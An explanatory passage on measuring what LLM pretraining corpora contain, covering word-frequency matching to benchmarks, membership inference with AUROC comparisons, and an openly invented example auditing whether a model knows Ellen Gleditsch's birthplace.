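Counting words is much easier than counting facts, but nearly every large corpus contains nearly every common word. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measured how closely a corpus's word frequencies match those of a benchmark. If Q(w) is a word's share of the benchmark and P(w) its share of the corpus, the measure is

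−Σ Q(w) log₂ P(w).

This is the average surprisal of the benchmark's words for someone who knows only how often each word occurs in the corpus. A word that makes up one in 1,024 words of a corpus has a surprisal of 10 bits. If the same word makes up only one in 4,096 words of a second corpus, its surprisal there is 12 bits. If the word accounts for 5% of the benchmark, this difference makes the average 0.1 bits higher for the second corpus.

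The researchers trained new models on four web corpora and tested them without examples in the prompt. All four corpora contained almost the entire vocabulary of the benchmarks, so missing words could not explain the differences in accuracy. In the main comparison, which used 3.4-billion-parameter models and three of the corpora, a closer match in word frequency between corpus and benchmark was associated with higher accuracy on all eight benchmarks.

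Corpora differ in many other ways, so Kim and colleagues also selected documents within a single corpus. They trained a model on the 20% of FineWeb-Edu whose words best matched seven benchmarks. Its accuracy on those benchmarks was 64.6%, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on the same amount of randomly chosen text. On four other benchmarks, the first model scored 45.6% and the second 44.9%. Matching the vocabulary therefore helped mainly on the benchmarks used for the selection, and the researchers describe the gain as an upper limit because they knew those benchmarks in advance.

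The measure ignores which words occur together, so a corpus could match a question about Gleditsch's birthplace well without connecting her with the town. It also failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. Similar word frequencies can help explain benchmark scores, but they are poor evidence that a corpus covers particular facts.

### Testing for a text in a secret corpus

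Most commercial developers keep their corpora secret. An outsider can estimate the date at which such a corpus ends from the model's surprisal at text from each year. With access to the model's weights, an outsider can also roughly estimate how often some terms occurred in the corpus. Researchers use membership inference to find out whether a model trained on a particular text, usually by checking whether the model gives the text a higher probability than it would have without training on it.

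It is hard to know what that probability would have been. An encyclopedia article can be easy to predict because the model trained on it or because it resembles thousands of others. Comparing old texts with new ones makes the problem worse, because simple classifiers can tell such sets apart without querying the language model, as Das and colleagues showed.

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a given text, and a comparison model that did not train on that text helps. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many such comparison models, with up to one billion parameters. Membership inference did better than chance, but its AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

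Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, in the original order, but replaced a small part of the text with new documents. They matched candidate documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then tossed a coin to choose which one of each pair to include. They used the original model as the comparison because it had trained on the same data without the replacements.

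The main results cover 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before, each included once. Training on a document raised the probability of its average token by about 2% more than that of its partner. The table shows how well different comparison models separated included documents from those left out.

| Comparison model | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (best method) | 0.566 |
| Published copy from before the final stage | 0.603 |
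| Same data in another order | 0.745 |
| Original model with the same data order | 0.767 |

No outsider would have a comparison as close as the one in the last row. Even with it, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the excluded documents caught only 3.8% of the included ones. If an auditor applied the test to a million documents, 2,000 of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 76 and wrongly flag about 9,980. Fewer than 1% of the flagged documents would be from the training data.

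The evidence is much stronger for groups of documents and for repeated text. Averaging the scores of 20 documents raised the AUROC to 0.990 with the closest comparison model. For arXiv papers, the share caught at the same false-alarm rate rose from 6% after one copy to about 79% after eight. An auditor might therefore be able to show that a developer used a large collection, given a good comparison model and similar documents known to be outside the corpus.

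Because most of the added text was arXiv papers, the model's predictions also improved for arXiv papers it had never trained on. This improvement was almost twice as large as the extra gain from training on a particular paper. It makes membership inference harder, so someone asking about copyright needs to remove it. It may be the most interesting result for coverage, though, because coverage depends on whether the corpus contained any text on a subject, not one specific document. The experiment measured the effect only for broad sources such as arXiv, so it's unclear whether it would be detectable for a subject as narrow as one chemist.

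### One birthplace in three tests

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an open model's training corpus covers Ellen Gleditsch's birthplace, the Norwegian town of Mandal. The results below are invented, but each could occur.

The auditor first asks "Where was Ellen Gleditsch born?" eight times. The model answers Oslo seven times and Mandal, the correct answer, once. Its accuracy of 12.5% is below the 25% needed for a weak label, so the question bank lists the fact as unknown.

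Next, the auditor asks the model for everything it can recall about her. The model begins with her nationality and her work on radioactivity, then writes that she came from Mandal, which the auditor counts as correct. The earlier sentences may have helped by recreating the context in which the fact appeared in the training data. It could also be luck, since the model gave the right answer once in the first test.

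The auditor then searches the corpus for "Gleditsch was born in Mandal" and finds nothing. A search for documents that contain both names finds three. One calls her "a native of Mandal", while the other two are long lists of Norwegian people and places that don't connect her to Mandal. The exact search alone would miss the fact, and counting all three documents would overstate its coverage. The auditor has to read the documents to find that only one supports the fact.

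Other combinations of results would point to other explanations.

| Question bank | Open recall | Corpus search | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Found | The model learned the fact but recalls it unreliably |
| Wrong | Left out | Found | The model did not learn the fact or can't recall it |
| Correct | Left out | Not found | The model guessed, or the search missed another wording |
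| Wrong | Left out | Not found | The corpus probably lacks the fact |

In the second case, the auditor could use the passage-completion test from Calderon and colleagues to check whether the model has encoded the fact.

If the corpus were secret, the auditor would have only the first two tests. Membership inference on a biography of Gleditsch would probably be inconclusive. Even a reliable negative result would show only that the biography was not in the corpus, and the model could have learned her birthplace from any other text that mentions it.
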